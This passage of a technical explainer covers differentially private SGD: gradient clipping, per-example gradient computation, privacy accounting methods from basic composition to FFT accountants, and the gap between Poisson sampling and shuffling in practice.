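In practice, DP-SGD often works well with a small clipping threshold $C$. Chen, Wu and Hong attribute this to symmetry. If the gradients lie symmetrically around their mean, the average clipped gradient does not point against the true gradient. But even with symmetric gradients, SGD can stop far from the minimum. With two examples at −3 and 3 and $C = 1$, the clipped gradients cancel everywhere between −2 and 2, although the minimum is at 0. Their theorem guarantees progress only if some gradients lie within $C/4$ of the mean.

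They found that the gradients became roughly symmetric soon after training began on two real datasets. They judged this from random two-dimensional projections, which could miss an asymmetry in a few important directions. They also proposed adding noise before clipping, which reduces the bias but makes the updates more variable.

### Choosing the threshold

A higher threshold reduces the bias but increases the noise, whose standard deviation is $\sigma C$. In the example with two weights, $C = 5$ would leave all three gradients unchanged and make the noise five times as large. The original gradients add up to (2.7, 2.4), but with $C = 0.5$ the clipped ones would add up to (0, 0.3), so the first weight would receive only noise.

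Abadi and colleagues suggest setting $C$ to the median length of the unclipped gradients during training. This median depends on the private records, so the developer must estimate it privately or on public data. Quantile clipping adjusts the threshold during training so that a chosen share of the gradients stays below it. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026), in a chapter based on work by Shulgin and Richtárik, shows that this method has a bias similar to that of a constant threshold. A suitable schedule for the quantile and the step size can reduce this bias.

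Automatic clipping removes the need to choose a threshold by scaling every gradient, short or long, to nearly the same length. The threshold then multiplies the whole update, including the noise, so the developer can treat it as part of the step size. But scaling up short gradients distorts the average in a new way. *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (2026) measured the bias during training and found that it was generally larger for two such methods than for ordinary DP-SGD, though of the same order of magnitude. The main advantage of automatic clipping is therefore easier tuning.

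In *Curvature-Aware Clipping*, Xu, Ranbaduge and colleagues (2026) try to reduce clipping bias by changing how DP-SGD measures a gradient's length. Their method gives less weight to coordinates in which gradients tend to be large, so clipping shortens these gradients less. Those coordinates also receive more noise and the others less, with the total variance unchanged. The method estimates the typical size of each coordinate from earlier noisy gradients. This is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. In tests on nine datasets, accuracy was 1.3 percentage points higher than with ordinary DP-SGD in one case and at most 0.5 points higher in the others. These small gains suggest that clipping bias was not the main source of error in those tests.

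Developers can also clip each layer of a network separately. Abadi and colleagues limited each layer's gradient to length 4 on MNIST. With two layers, one example's full gradient can then have length up to $4\sqrt{2} \approx 5.7$, and the accountant has to include the privacy loss from both layers. Separate clipping lets a program clip a layer's gradients as soon as it has computed them, without waiting for the rest of the network.

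### Computing one gradient per example

Ordinary training software computes only the combined gradient of a batch. Storing a separate gradient for each of 250 examples in a model with a billion weights would take 250 billion numbers, or a terabyte at four bytes each.

One way to reduce memory use is to process a few examples at a time, clip each example's gradient and add it to a running sum. Abadi and colleagues call the full group of examples behind one noisy update a "lot", as distinct from the smaller batches that fit in memory. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) uses this technique and calls it "microbatching". The technique still clips each example's gradient separately, unlike TensorFlow's version of microbatching, so the noise and the privacy loss stay the same.

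Other methods avoid storing the gradients, because clipping needs only their lengths. In a linear layer that processes one input vector $a$ per example, the example's gradient is the product $a e^\top$, where $e$ is the error signal that reaches the layer's output, so its length is $\|a\| \|e\|$. For a layer of 8,192 by 2,048 weights, the program stores 10,240 numbers per example instead of 16.8 million. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) attributes this idea to Goodfellow, and later extensions of it to Lee and Kifer, among others.

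Lee and Kifer's fast gradient clipping runs backpropagation twice. The first pass finds the length $\|g_i\|$ of each example's gradient. The method then multiplies each example's loss by $\min(1, C/\|g_i\|)$, and an ordinary second pass over the sum of these weighted losses directly produces the sum of the clipped gradients.

With text, a layer processes many tokens (words or parts of words) per example, and the gradient is a sum of products $a_t e_t^\top$ over the tokens. Its squared length is

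$$\sum_{s,t} \langle a_s, a_t\rangle \langle e_s, e_t\rangle .$$

Ghost clipping computes the norm of each text's gradient from two tables, each with one entry for every pair of tokens. For a text of 256 tokens, the tables hold 131,000 numbers in total, far fewer than the 16.8 million in the layer's gradient. For 4,096 tokens, they hold 33.6 million, twice as many as the gradient.

Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, save memory on long texts by estimating each gradient's length from random projections. On texts of 4,096 tokens, this reduced peak memory by 39% for the largest layer of Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. If an estimate is too low, a gradient can still be longer than $C$ after clipping, so the privacy proof has to account for the random error. In one setting, this raised the required noise multiplier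 from 4.07 to 4.35.

These shortcuts usually compute the squared length of the whole gradient by adding up the squared lengths for different groups of weights. This fails for models that use the same weights in two places, as many language models do for their input and output words. If the two contributions to the gradient are identical, the true length is $\sqrt{2}$ times the computed one, and the noise is too small for the stated guarantee.

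The remaining slowdown depends heavily on the model and the software. *JAX-Privacy* (2026) reports almost no slowdown in the best cases with the library it describes, and a more than tenfold slowdown in some cases with Opacus, a PyTorch library.

### Larger batches and other kinds of noise

Dividing by $b$ leaves noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma C/b$ in the average gradient. Doubling the batch size therefore halves the noise, while the average gradient stays about the same length. But a larger batch also increases the privacy loss per step, because each record is more likely to be in the sample. In their experiments, Abadi and colleagues found that the best batch size was roughly the square root of the number of training examples.

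Even then, the noise can be longer than the gradient. Their MNIST network had about 71,000 weights, and one experiment used $b = 600$, $\sigma = 4$ and a threshold of 4 per layer. The noise in each averaged gradient was typically about 7 in length, while the clipped average could not exceed 5.7. The network still reached 95% accuracy because the noise is independent from step to step. Over 10,000 steps of equal size, the total noise grows only 100-fold, while gradients that keep pointing in a similar direction add up in full.

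Changing the shape of the noise has brought little improvement so far. Laplace noise normally requires a limit on the sum of a gradient's absolute coordinates, which can be $\sqrt{d}$ times its Euclidean length for a gradient with $d$ coordinates. For a model with 125 million weights, that factor is about 11,000, so clipping to such a limit removes most of the signal. In *LAP2*, Mohammady, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a way to calculate the privacy loss of Laplace noise with ordinary clipping, which limits only the Euclidean length. When they fine-tuned a language model of this size at epsilon = 0.54, accuracy was 87.9%, compared with 87.2% for Gaussian noise and 49.0% for the usual Laplace method. The small gain over Gaussian noise is consistent with Wei and colleagues' finding that, for a single release, no additive noise beats Gaussian noise in the limit of high dimensions.

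Another approach correlates the Gaussian noise across steps, so that later noise cancels part of the earlier noise. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* covers these methods.

### What each method requires

DP-SGD requires more changes to the training program than the bolt-on approach, but far fewer assumptions about the loss. Software can handle much of the extra work. For example, Opacus by default replaces the developer's data loader with one that samples each example independently, as *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) describes. The usual privacy calculation assumes that nobody learns which examples each step used. If that information becomes public, training still has a privacy guarantee, but with a larger epsilon.

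| | Bolt-on approach | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Ordinary SGD with a fixed number of passes and restricted step sizes, plus projection for regularised losses; noise once at the end | A separate gradient for each example, random sampling, clipping and noise at every step |
| Loss | Convex and smooth, with known constants | Any loss with gradients, provided that each example's gradient depends on no other record |
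| What must stay secret | The noise; the seed may be public | The noise and, for the usual epsilon, the examples used at each step; the initial weights may be public |

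## Privacy accounting: one release against thousands

The bolt-on approach releases one noisy vector, so its privacy accounting uses the Gaussian rule only once. The number of steps affects the accounting only through the sensitivity.

DP-SGD releases a noisy gradient at every step, and a privacy accountant has to bound their combined privacy loss. Abadi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a run of 10,000 steps, or 100 passes over the data, in which each step includes a record with probability $q = 0.01$. The noise multiplier is $\sigma = 4$ and delta is $10^{-5}$. The epsilon computed for this same run ranges from 325 to about 0.94, depending on the accounting method.

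### Basic and advanced composition

Under basic composition, if one release is $(\varepsilon_1, \delta_1)$-differentially private and a second is $(\varepsilon_2, \delta_2)$-differentially private, the two together are $(\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2, \delta_1 + \delta_2)$-differentially private. The rule still holds if the second computation depends on the first output, as in SGD, where each gradient depends on weights computed from earlier noisy gradients. For 10,000 steps with an epsilon of 0.01 each, the total epsilon is 100.

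This total assumes that every step has the largest possible privacy loss, always with the same sign. But the loss is random, and much of it cancels because some outputs are more likely under the true dataset and others under its neighbour. If a step's loss always lies between $-\varepsilon_0$ and $\varepsilon_0$, its average is at most $\varepsilon_0(e^{\varepsilon_0} - 1)$, which is close to $\varepsilon_0^2$ for small $\varepsilon_0$. The fluctuations of the total loss around its average grow only with the square root of the number of steps.

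Advanced composition, also called strong composition, turns this into a theorem. In the form that Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, give, $T$ releases that are each $(\varepsilon_0, \delta_0)$-differentially private have a total epsilon of

$$\varepsilon_0\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta')} + T\varepsilon_0\,(e^{\varepsilon_0} - 1)$$

and a total delta of $T\delta_0 + \delta'$, where the developer chooses $\delta'$. For 10,000 steps with $\varepsilon_0 = 0.01$ and $\delta' = 10^{-5}$, the two terms are 4.8 and 1.0, so the total is 5.8 instead of 100.

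The second term grows in proportion to $T$ and exceeds the first when each step leaks more. With $\varepsilon_0 = 0.1$, the first term is 48 and the second is 105. Advanced composition therefore gives a useful result only if each step has a very small epsilon. A single Gaussian release with $\sigma = 4$ has an epsilon above 1 at the tiny deltas that this sum requires.

### Subsampling amplification

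Random sampling reduces the epsilon of each step. Let $Q$ be the output distribution of a step without a certain record, and $P$ the distribution when the record is in the mini-batch. If the batch includes the record with probability $q$ and nobody learns whether it did, the output distribution is $(1-q)Q + qP$. Suppose the step without sampling is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private. For any set $S$ of outputs,

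$$(1-q)\,Q(S) + q\,P(S) \le (1-q)\,Q(S) + q\big(e^{\varepsilon}Q(S) + \delta\big) = \big(1 + q(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)\big)\,Q(S) + q\delta .$$

The sampled step therefore has an epsilon of $\ln(1 + q(e^{\varepsilon} - 1))$ and a delta of $q\delta$, and a similar argument gives the same values in the other direction. For small epsilons, the new epsilon is close to $q\varepsilon$. With $q = 0.01$, an epsilon of 1 falls to 0.017. Sampling helps much less when epsilon is large. An epsilon of 10 falls only to 5.4, because on the rare occasions when the batch includes the record, the output reveals its presence.

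These formulas give a first estimate of the total epsilon in Abadi and colleagues' run. At a delta of $5 \times 10^{-8}$, the classical Gaussian rule gives each step an epsilon of 1.46. Sampling lowers this to 0.0325 and the delta to $5 \times 10^{-10}$. Basic composition over 10,000 steps then gives a total epsilon of 325. Advanced composition, with the other half of the delta budget as $\delta'$, gives 27, or 17 if the exact Gaussian condition replaces the classical rule.

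Abadi and colleagues report an epsilon of 9.34 for strong composition. The calculation above gives almost exactly this figure if each step's epsilon after sampling is approximated as $q\varepsilon = 0.0146$, but the correct value is 0.0325, more than twice as large. The run does satisfy epsilon = 9.34, but this can be proved only with tighter methods than strong composition with the classical rule. The paper's comparison therefore understates how much its method improved on strong composition.

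### The moments accountant

Both composition theorems describe a step by a single pair of epsilon and delta. A Gaussian release satisfies infinitely many such pairs, one for every epsilon, and no choice among them is best for the sum. Abadi and colleagues' moments accountant instead records how the privacy loss $\mathcal{L}$ of a step is distributed, through the quantity

$$\alpha(\lambda) = \max \, \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda \mathcal{L}}\big]$$

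for a range of positive numbers $\lambda$. The maximum covers all neighbouring datasets and all possible outputs of earlier steps. A large $\lambda$ gives more weight to rare, large losses.

The accountant relies on two properties:

1. Additivity. The total loss of a run is the sum of the losses of its steps, so $e^{\lambda \mathcal{L}}$ is a product with one factor per step. Given the earlier outputs, the expected value of each factor is at most $e^{\alpha_t(\lambda)}$. The whole run therefore has $\alpha(\lambda) \le \sum_t \alpha_t(\lambda)$.
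2. Tail bound. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the total loss is at least $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{\alpha(\lambda) - \lambda\varepsilon}$. The run is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private for the smallest value of this expression over all $\lambda$.

For a fixed delta, the tail bound gives $\varepsilon = (\alpha(\lambda) + \ln(1/\delta))/\lambda$, and the developer uses the $\lambda$ that makes this smallest.

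A short calculation comes close to the published result. Only the noise along the record's gradient matters, so one can treat the output as a single number. Without the record its density is $p_0$, a normal density with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. With the record in the batch it is $p_1$, which has mean 1. Sampling mixes the two into $p_0(1 + qV)$, where $V = p_1/p_0 - 1$. Under $p_0$, $V$ has mean 0 and variance $e^{1/\sigma^2} - 1$. When the record is in the dataset,

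$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda \mathcal{L}}\big] = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[(1 + qV)^{\lambda+1}\big] \approx 1 + \frac{\lambda(\lambda+1)}{2}\,q^2\big(e^{1/\sigma^2} - 1\big) .$$

The term in $q$ disappears because $V$ averages to zero, so the loss shrinks with the square of the sampling probability.

For $q = 0.01$, $\sigma = 4$ and $\lambda = 19$, this gives $\alpha(19) \approx 0.001225$ per step and 12.25 over 10,000 steps. Since $\ln(1/\delta) = 11.51$, epsilon is $(12.25 + 11.51)/19 = 1.25$. Abadi and colleagues compute the expectations by numerical integration and get 1.26. They found that checking $\lambda$ up to 32 was enough for their settings.

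The advantage over strong composition grows with the length of training. After 400 passes instead of 100, the moments accountant gives an epsilon of 2.55, while strong composition gives 24.22 by the paper's calculation. As long as epsilon is moderate, it grows roughly in proportion to $q\sqrt{T}$, so quadrupling the number of steps doubles it. Conversely, Gopi and colleagues point out that an accountant that lowers the computed epsilon from 2 to 1 allows four times as many passes for the same privacy budget.

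### Rényi differential privacy

Rényi differential privacy, which Ilya Mironov introduced in 2017, describes the same information in standard mathematical terms. The Rényi divergence of order $a > 1$ between two output distributions is

$$D_a(P \,\|\, Q) = \frac{1}{a-1}\,\ln \mathbb{E}_{Q}\!\left[\left(\frac{P}{Q}\right)^{a}\right],$$

and a procedure satisfies the definition at order $a$ if this divergence stays below a stated limit for all neighbouring datasets. At order $\lambda + 1$, the largest divergence is $\alpha(\lambda)/\lambda$. Rényi limits therefore add up over steps like the moments do, and a run can combine steps with different noise levels or sampling rates.

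The first moments accountants stored a table of values up to some maximum $\lambda$. *Subsampled Rényi Differential Privacy and Analytical Moments Accountant* (2018) describes a version that stores the formulas instead and searches all orders for the best one. Such accountants take the same computing time regardless of the number of steps.

Even when a Rényi accountant's limits are exact, the final conversion to epsilon and delta gives only an upper bound. *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (2021) attributes part of the accountant's overestimate of privacy loss to this conversion.

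### Tracking the whole distribution

Current numerical accountants avoid the conversion by computing the distribution of the total privacy loss, $\mathcal{L}$. The exact delta for a given epsilon is the average of $\max(0, 1 - e^{\varepsilon - \mathcal{L}})$ over all outputs. The distribution of $\mathcal{L}$ after $T$ steps is the $T$-fold convolution of the one-step distribution.

Koskela, Jälkö and Honkela (2019), in *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT*, compute this convolution with the fast Fourier transform (FFT), an efficient algorithm for splitting a function into waves. Their accountant works as follows:

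1. Compute the density of the loss for one sampled step, which is one-dimensional however many weights the model has.
2. Cut it off at a large positive and negative value, and store it on an evenly spaced grid.
3. Transform it, raise every entry to the power $T$, and transform it back. This gives the density of the total loss.
4. Add up the contributions to delta, and search for the epsilon that gives the required delta.

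The approximation converges quickly as grid points are added. For $q = 0.01$, $\sigma = 1.5$, 10,000 steps and epsilon = 1, delta was 0.0491 with 50,000 grid points and 0.0496 with 100,000. A further 32-fold increase in grid points changed delta by less than 0.00001.

Gopi and colleagues reduced the computing time for $T$ identical steps to roughly $\sqrt{T}$, and their program returns upper and lower bounds on epsilon that nearly coincide. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (Feldman and Shenfeld, 2026) describes the FFT approach as now standard for DP-SGD and supported by several software libraries.

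The tighter calculation matters most when the noise is low. In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) computed epsilon both ways for a single pass of 10,000 steps, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$. The Rényi bound was 3.43, and the bound from the whole distribution was 1.96.

A simple formula gives a good estimate for the run of Abadi and colleagues. The sum of many small, independent losses is nearly normal, so by the central limit theorem the whole run resembles one Gaussian release. *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) gives the size of that release as

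$$\mu = q\sqrt{T\big(e^{1/\sigma^2} - 1\big)},$$

where $1/\mu$ plays the part of the noise multiplier. For this run $\mu = 0.254$, and the exact Gaussian condition gives epsilon = 0.94. The moments calculation above used the same $q^2(e^{1/\sigma^2} - 1)$, so nearly all of the difference between 1.26 and 0.94 comes from the slack in Markov's inequality.

| Accounting method for $q = 0.01$, $\sigma = 4$, 10,000 steps, delta = $10^{-5}$ | Epsilon |
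|---|---|
| Basic composition, with amplification | 325 |
| Strong composition, with the exact amplification formula | 27 |
| Strong composition, as Abadi and colleagues report it | 9.34 |
| Moments accountant | 1.26 |
| Central limit approximation | about 0.94 |

The central limit formula only estimates epsilon, and the estimate can be much too low. Gopi and colleagues show this for $q = 0.001$ and $\sigma = 0.8$. When the noise is low and the sampling rate tiny, most of the risk comes from a few steps with large privacy losses, which a normal curve doesn't capture. With $\sigma = 4$, each step leaks very little, and correcting for the remaining skew changes epsilon by less than 0.01. A published guarantee still needs an accountant that computes an upper bound.

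### The noise that reaches the final weights

Privacy accounting also lets us compare how much noise the two methods leave in the final weights at the same epsilon and delta. The comparison is simplest for a linear loss. Its gradients do not depend on the weights, so noise from an early step stays in the weights unchanged. The following calculation assumes a linear loss and makes other simplifications. It also treats every DP-SGD step as revealed, ignoring any reduction in privacy loss from hiding the intermediate weights.

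Let $S$ be the most that one record can change the sum of the gradients in a batch. For replace-one neighbours, $S = 2L$, and DP-SGD with $C = L$ clips no gradients. Training makes $k$ passes over $m$ records in batches of $b$, with a constant step size $\eta$, so it takes $T = km/b$ steps.

The bolt-on approach has a sensitivity of $k\eta S/b$. With a noise multiplier $z$, the noise on each final weight has a standard deviation of

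$$\frac{z\,k\,\eta\,S}{b} .$$

DP-SGD adds noise with standard deviation $z_s S$ to every sum, where $z_s$ is the multiplier for one step. The update multiplies this noise by $\eta/b$, and the noise of $T$ independent steps adds up to

$$\frac{z_s\,\eta\,S\sqrt{T}}{b} .$$

We still need to find the $z_s$ that gives the same privacy as the single release with multiplier $z$. The loss of one Gaussian release with multiplier $z_s$ is normal with mean $1/(2z_s^2)$ and variance $1/z_s^2$, so the total loss of $n$ releases is normal with mean $n/(2z_s^2)$ and variance $n/z_s^2$. This is exactly the loss of one release with multiplier $z_s/\sqrt{n}$.

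With full batches, $b = m$ and $T = k$, and every step uses every record. Equal privacy requires $z_s = z\sqrt{k}$. The noise on each final weight is then $z\sqrt{k}\,\eta S\sqrt{k}/m = zk\eta S/m$, the same as in the bolt-on approach.

With mini-batches in a fixed, public order, there is no amplification. Each record takes part in only one step per pass, so its privacy loss again comes from $k$ releases and $z_s = z\sqrt{k}$ is enough. A result by Balle and Wang that Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD*, restate confirms this for a single pass: disjoint batches cost no more privacy than one Gaussian release. But DP-SGD has to add noise at all $km/b$ steps, because each step has to protect the records in its own batch. The noise on each final weight is

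$$\frac{z\sqrt{k}\,\eta\,S}{b}\sqrt{\frac{km}{b}} = \frac{z\,k\,\eta\,S}{b}\sqrt{\frac{m}{b}},$$

which is $\sqrt{m/b}$ times the bolt-on noise. With 10,000 records and batches of 50, that factor is about 14.

Secret random sampling removes roughly this factor. With $q = b/m$ and enough noise per step, the central limit formula simplifies to $\mu \approx q\sqrt{T}/z_s$. The same form holds for replace-one neighbours if one measures the multiplier against $S = 2C$. Setting $\mu = 1/z$ gives $z_s = zq\sqrt{T}$, and the noise on each final weight becomes

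$$\frac{z\,q\,T\,\eta\,S}{b} = \frac{z\,k\,\eta\,S}{b},$$

since $qT = k$. This is again the bolt-on noise.

In the earlier logistic regression example, which this calculation treats as if its loss were linear, the values for epsilon = 0.5 and delta = $10^{-6}$ are:

| Method | Noise multiplier | Noise on each final weight |
|---|---|---|
| Bolt-on approach | 8.06, once | 0.032 |
| Noise at each of 2,000 steps, batches in a public order | 25.5 per step | 0.46 |
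| Noise at each of 2,000 steps, secret random batches | about 1.8 per step | about 0.032 |

For convex losses, adding noise once to the trained weights requires the same level of noise as a well-analysed DP-SGD run. DP-SGD achieves that level only if nobody observes which examples it samples, whereas adding noise once does so even if the order of the data is known.

Several things can change this balance. When the noise per step is low, amplification is weaker than in the simplified formula. At $\sigma = 0.5$, $\sqrt{e^{1/\sigma^2} - 1}$ is 7.3, while $1/\sigma$ is only 2, so DP-SGD needs more noise than the bolt-on approach. On the other hand, a curved loss pulls the weights back towards the minimum, which reduces the effect of noise from early steps. DP-SGD can also use a clipping threshold far below $L$, which reduces the noise but introduces some bias.

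### Poisson sampling in the proof, shuffling in the code

The amplification argument relies on independent sampling at every step, known as Poisson sampling. Most training programs shuffle the dataset and cut it into equal-sized batches. Abadi and colleagues did this "for efficiency" but assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis".

There are strong practical reasons to shuffle the data instead of using Poisson sampling. Drawing random records is slow when a dataset does not fit in memory. Poisson batches also vary in size, and Chua and colleagues note that some software has to recompile the program whenever the size changes. Few libraries besides Opacus offer Poisson sampling. *DP-λCGD* (2026) describes the practice of training with shuffled data while reporting Poisson guarantees as common but undesirable.

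#### How large the gap is

Chua and colleagues measured the difference for one pass of 10,000 steps at delta = $10^{-6}$. To compare the samplers fairly, they used a third kind of neighbour, in which a null record with a gradient of zero replaces the real one. The dataset stays the same size, but the sensitivity is $C$, as with add-or-remove neighbours.

| Noise multiplier | Epsilon with Poisson sampling | Epsilon with shuffling |
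|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.994 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

At $\sigma = 0.5$, a fixed public order would give 10.997, so shuffling provides almost no amplification there.

The cause is the fixed batch size, which makes it possible to infer from the other records' contributions which batch contains the record under attack. Suppose that the clipped gradients are single numbers and that every other record contributes −1. The target contributes 1, or 0 if it is the null record. An ordinary batch of $b$ records sums to $-b$, a batch with the target to $-b + 2$, and a batch with the null record to $-b + 1$. If the noise is low, an attacker can find the batch with the unusual sum and only has to decide whether it is off by 2 or by 1, as if there had been no sampling. With Poisson sampling, the null record doesn't replace another record, so including it doesn't change the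 batch's sum.

This is a worst case, and a real dataset may leak much less. But auditors, who attack trained models to test their guarantees, have also found a gap. Che and Xu (2026), in *Privacy Amplification Without Independence*, cite audits that put it at up to four times the reported guarantee. *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) proves that the gap can persist over several passes, even if the program reshuffles the data before each one.

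A developer who shuffles can still claim the guarantee for a fixed order, because it holds for every order separately. In Abadi and colleagues' run, each record would take part in exactly 100 steps, one per pass. With $\sigma = 4$, those 100 steps are equivalent to a single release with a noise multiplier of 0.4. Epsilon is then 13.2 at delta = $10^{-5}$, compared with about 0.94 under Poisson sampling. The true value for shuffling could be much lower than 13.2, but Che and Xu describe a tight calculation as an open problem.

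Chua and colleagues prove that shuffling has a smaller delta than Poisson sampling when epsilon is large enough. Poisson sampling may by chance use a record far more often than expected, whereas shuffling uses it once per pass. However, epsilons that large offer little protection, and the result does not justify the usual practice of reporting Poisson guarantees at moderate epsilons.

#### Remedies

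The most direct remedy is to sample batches as the proof assumes. *Scalable DP-SGD* describes how to draw Poisson batches from very large datasets using massively parallel computation. At the same noise level, the resulting models were about as good as those trained with shuffling. To process batches of a fixed size, a program can randomly discard records from larger batches and pad smaller ones with zero-weight examples. Discarding records slightly weakens the privacy guarantee. *Counting on Dummies* (2026) analyses truncated batches whose sizes an observer can see, and proposes adding dummy records to mask the counts.

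Balls-and-bins sampling instead changes the sampler, putting each record independently into one randomly chosen batch per pass. Each record still appears exactly once per pass, as with shuffling, but batch sizes vary, and the positions of other records give no information about the target record's position. A program that already shuffles only needs to draw the batch sizes from the right binomial distributions and cut the shuffled data to match.

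Chua and colleagues prove that this sampler's guarantee is never worse than shuffling's. In the practical settings they examined, it was also similar to or better than Poisson sampling's. They trained models on two advertising datasets, with about 46 million and 16 million examples. At noise multipliers from 0.1 to 0.4, all three samplers gave models of similar quality. With little or no noise, Poisson sampling gave worse models than the other two.

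At first, the only precise way to compute the guarantee was to simulate the privacy loss many times, which is expensive for a small delta. Ordinary FFT accountants do not apply, because the steps are no longer independent: a record in one batch cannot be in another. For one pass of $T$ steps, the ratio of the two output densities is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \xi_t ,$$

where $\xi_t$ is the ratio if the record is in batch $t$. The accountant therefore has to add likelihood ratios, whereas composition adds their logarithms. The ratios can range from tiny to enormous, and no evenly spaced grid of practical size covers them accurately.

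In 2025, Vitaly Feldman and Moshe Shenfeld proved privacy bounds for a more general scheme, random allocation, in which each record takes part in $k$ randomly chosen steps out of $t$. They then built a numerical accountant. Its results show that, with Gaussian noise, random allocation gives slightly better privacy than Poisson sampling at the same noise and expected batch size in nearly all settings.

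Their newest algorithm, from October 2026, also makes the calculation fast. It uses a grid whose spacing doubles each time the ratio doubles, so the FFT works within each band. In an example with more than ten thousand training updates, the earlier accountant typically took more than an hour to reach a precision of 0.05 in epsilon. The new one took 0.012 seconds to compute the distribution for the sampling scheme and lowered the bound on epsilon from 0.985 to 0.92 for the same noise.

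*Leveraging Randomness in Model and Data Partitioning for Privacy Amplification* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for short runs. In a 10-step run, using each record in exactly 4 steps gave better Rényi guarantees at high orders than Poisson sampling, because Poisson sampling may use a record in many more than 4 steps.

These samplers usually give at least as much privacy as Poisson sampling, but Che and Xu showed that Poisson formulas are not always valid for them. The formulas are valid for a Rényi accountant that uses whole-number orders from 2 upwards, for attacks that test whether a record is present. They are not valid for accountants that track the whole loss distribution. With one use of each record in 64 steps and $\sigma = 1$, the Poisson formula gives a delta of exactly zero for attacks that test for a record's absence once epsilon exceeds 1.008, while the true delta there is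 about $5 \times 10^{-7}$.

Che and Xu find that the reported numbers would stay the same for one pass and the deltas that developers usually choose. The numbers can be wrong when the accountant combines several passes, because composition uses the entire distribution and an error in any part of it can carry over. Exact accountants for random allocation now exist, so there is little reason to risk this error.

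### The factor of two between neighbour definitions

The epsilons for Abadi and colleagues' run are for add-or-remove neighbours, so they need converting before a comparison with the bolt-on approach. Koskela and colleagues give the output distributions for both neighbour relations. For add-or-remove neighbours, one distribution is a mixture of normal densities centred at 0 and 1, and the other is a single normal density centred at 0. For replacement neighbours, the old and new records' gradients can point in opposite directions, so the second distribution becomes a mixture centred at 0 and −1.

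For the same run with the same noise, this roughly doubles $\mu$ in the example, from 0.254 to 0.50, and raises epsilon from 0.94 to about 2.0 at the same delta.

The bolt-on analysis can instead be adjusted to use null-record neighbours. The changed record then adds at most $\eta L/b$ per pass to the gap instead of $2\eta L/b$, which halves the sensitivity in the convex case. Either convention is legitimate, as long as both methods use the same one.

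### The privacy cost of tuning

Privacy accounting that covers only the final run leaves out part of the privacy loss if the developer chose the batch size, step size or clipping threshold by training on the same private records. The simplest valid approach is to treat every trial as a release and add up their privacy losses.

If a developer tries ten settings, each with the same privacy loss as Abadi and colleagues' run, the total privacy loss equals that of one run of 100,000 steps. Under the central limit formula, $\mu$ grows by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$ to 0.80, and epsilon rises from 0.94 to 3.4. Every trial would need roughly three times as much noise to bring epsilon back to 0.94.

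Tuning uses just as much of the privacy budget in the bolt-on approach. If the developer in the example releases ten models, each needs a multiplier of 25.5 instead of 8.06, and the noise on each weight rises from 0.032 to 0.10. The selection procedure of Wu and colleagues avoids the extra noise but leaves less training data for each model.

Adding up the privacy loss from every trial overstates the total when the developer releases only the best model. Abadi and colleagues cite a result by Gupta and colleagues that gives a lower privacy loss for this case. They also suggest trying fewer settings. In their experiments, accuracy depended more on the batch size and noise level than on the network structure. As a starting point, they recommend making the number of batches per pass through the data similar to the planned number of passes. They also found no need to lower the step size to a very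 small value late in training, because the noise keeps the weights from settling as precisely as such small steps would otherwise allow.

The decision to stop training can also depend on the data. Abadi and colleagues fixed the number of steps and the privacy parameters in advance, because the standard composition theorems do not automatically cover parameters adjusted during the run. An accountant that allows such adjustments needs separate proofs for reporting the privacy loss so far and for enforcing a limit set beforehand.

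## Whether SGD's own randomness counts as privacy

Two SGD runs on the same data with different seeds usually end with different weights, so an observer who sees an unusual weight cannot be sure whether it comes from an unusual record or from the seed. If this uncertainty counts towards the privacy guarantee, the developer can add less noise. Wu and colleagues count none of this randomness. Chen and colleagues count a record's random position in the order of the data, and the usual analysis of DP-SGD counts the secret choice of examples at each step. Hyland and Tople (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, count all the variation between seeds.

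### Guarantees that survive a published seed

Because the bolt-on proof holds for each seed separately, the developer can publish the seed and shuffle the data with any ordinary random generator.

The disadvantage is that the noise has to be large enough for the worst seed. For a strongly convex loss and a constant step size, Wu and colleagues first derive a bound that depends on the position of the changed record. Later steps shrink the effect of an early record, so the bound is largest for the last record. With 1,000 records and $\eta\gamma = 0.001$, the bound for the first record is only 37% of the bound for the last. The published sensitivity is the maximum over all positions, although a random permutation rarely puts a given record near the end.

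### The random position of a record

Chen and colleagues use this difference between positions to reduce the noise. Their algorithm permutes the data once, so the changed record is equally likely to be in any of the $M = m/b$ batches, and processes the batches in the same order in every pass. For each batch $j$, a short program computes a bound $\Delta_j$ on how far the change can move the final weights if the record is in that batch. Since the record's batch is random, the sensitivity is too, and they call it "randomized sensitivity".

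To turn the $M$ bounds into one guarantee, they use a lemma about mixtures. For two output distributions $P$ and $Q$, let

$$H_a(P, Q) = \mathbb{E}_Q\big[(P/Q)^a\big] = e^{(a-1) D_a(P \| Q)},$$

where $D_a$ is the Rényi divergence of order $a$. Let $P_j$ and $Q_j$ be the output distributions on the two neighbouring datasets when the record is in batch $j$. The overall distributions $P$ and $Q$ are the averages of these, and the lemma says that

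$$H_a(P, Q) \le \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} H_a(P_j, Q_j) .$$

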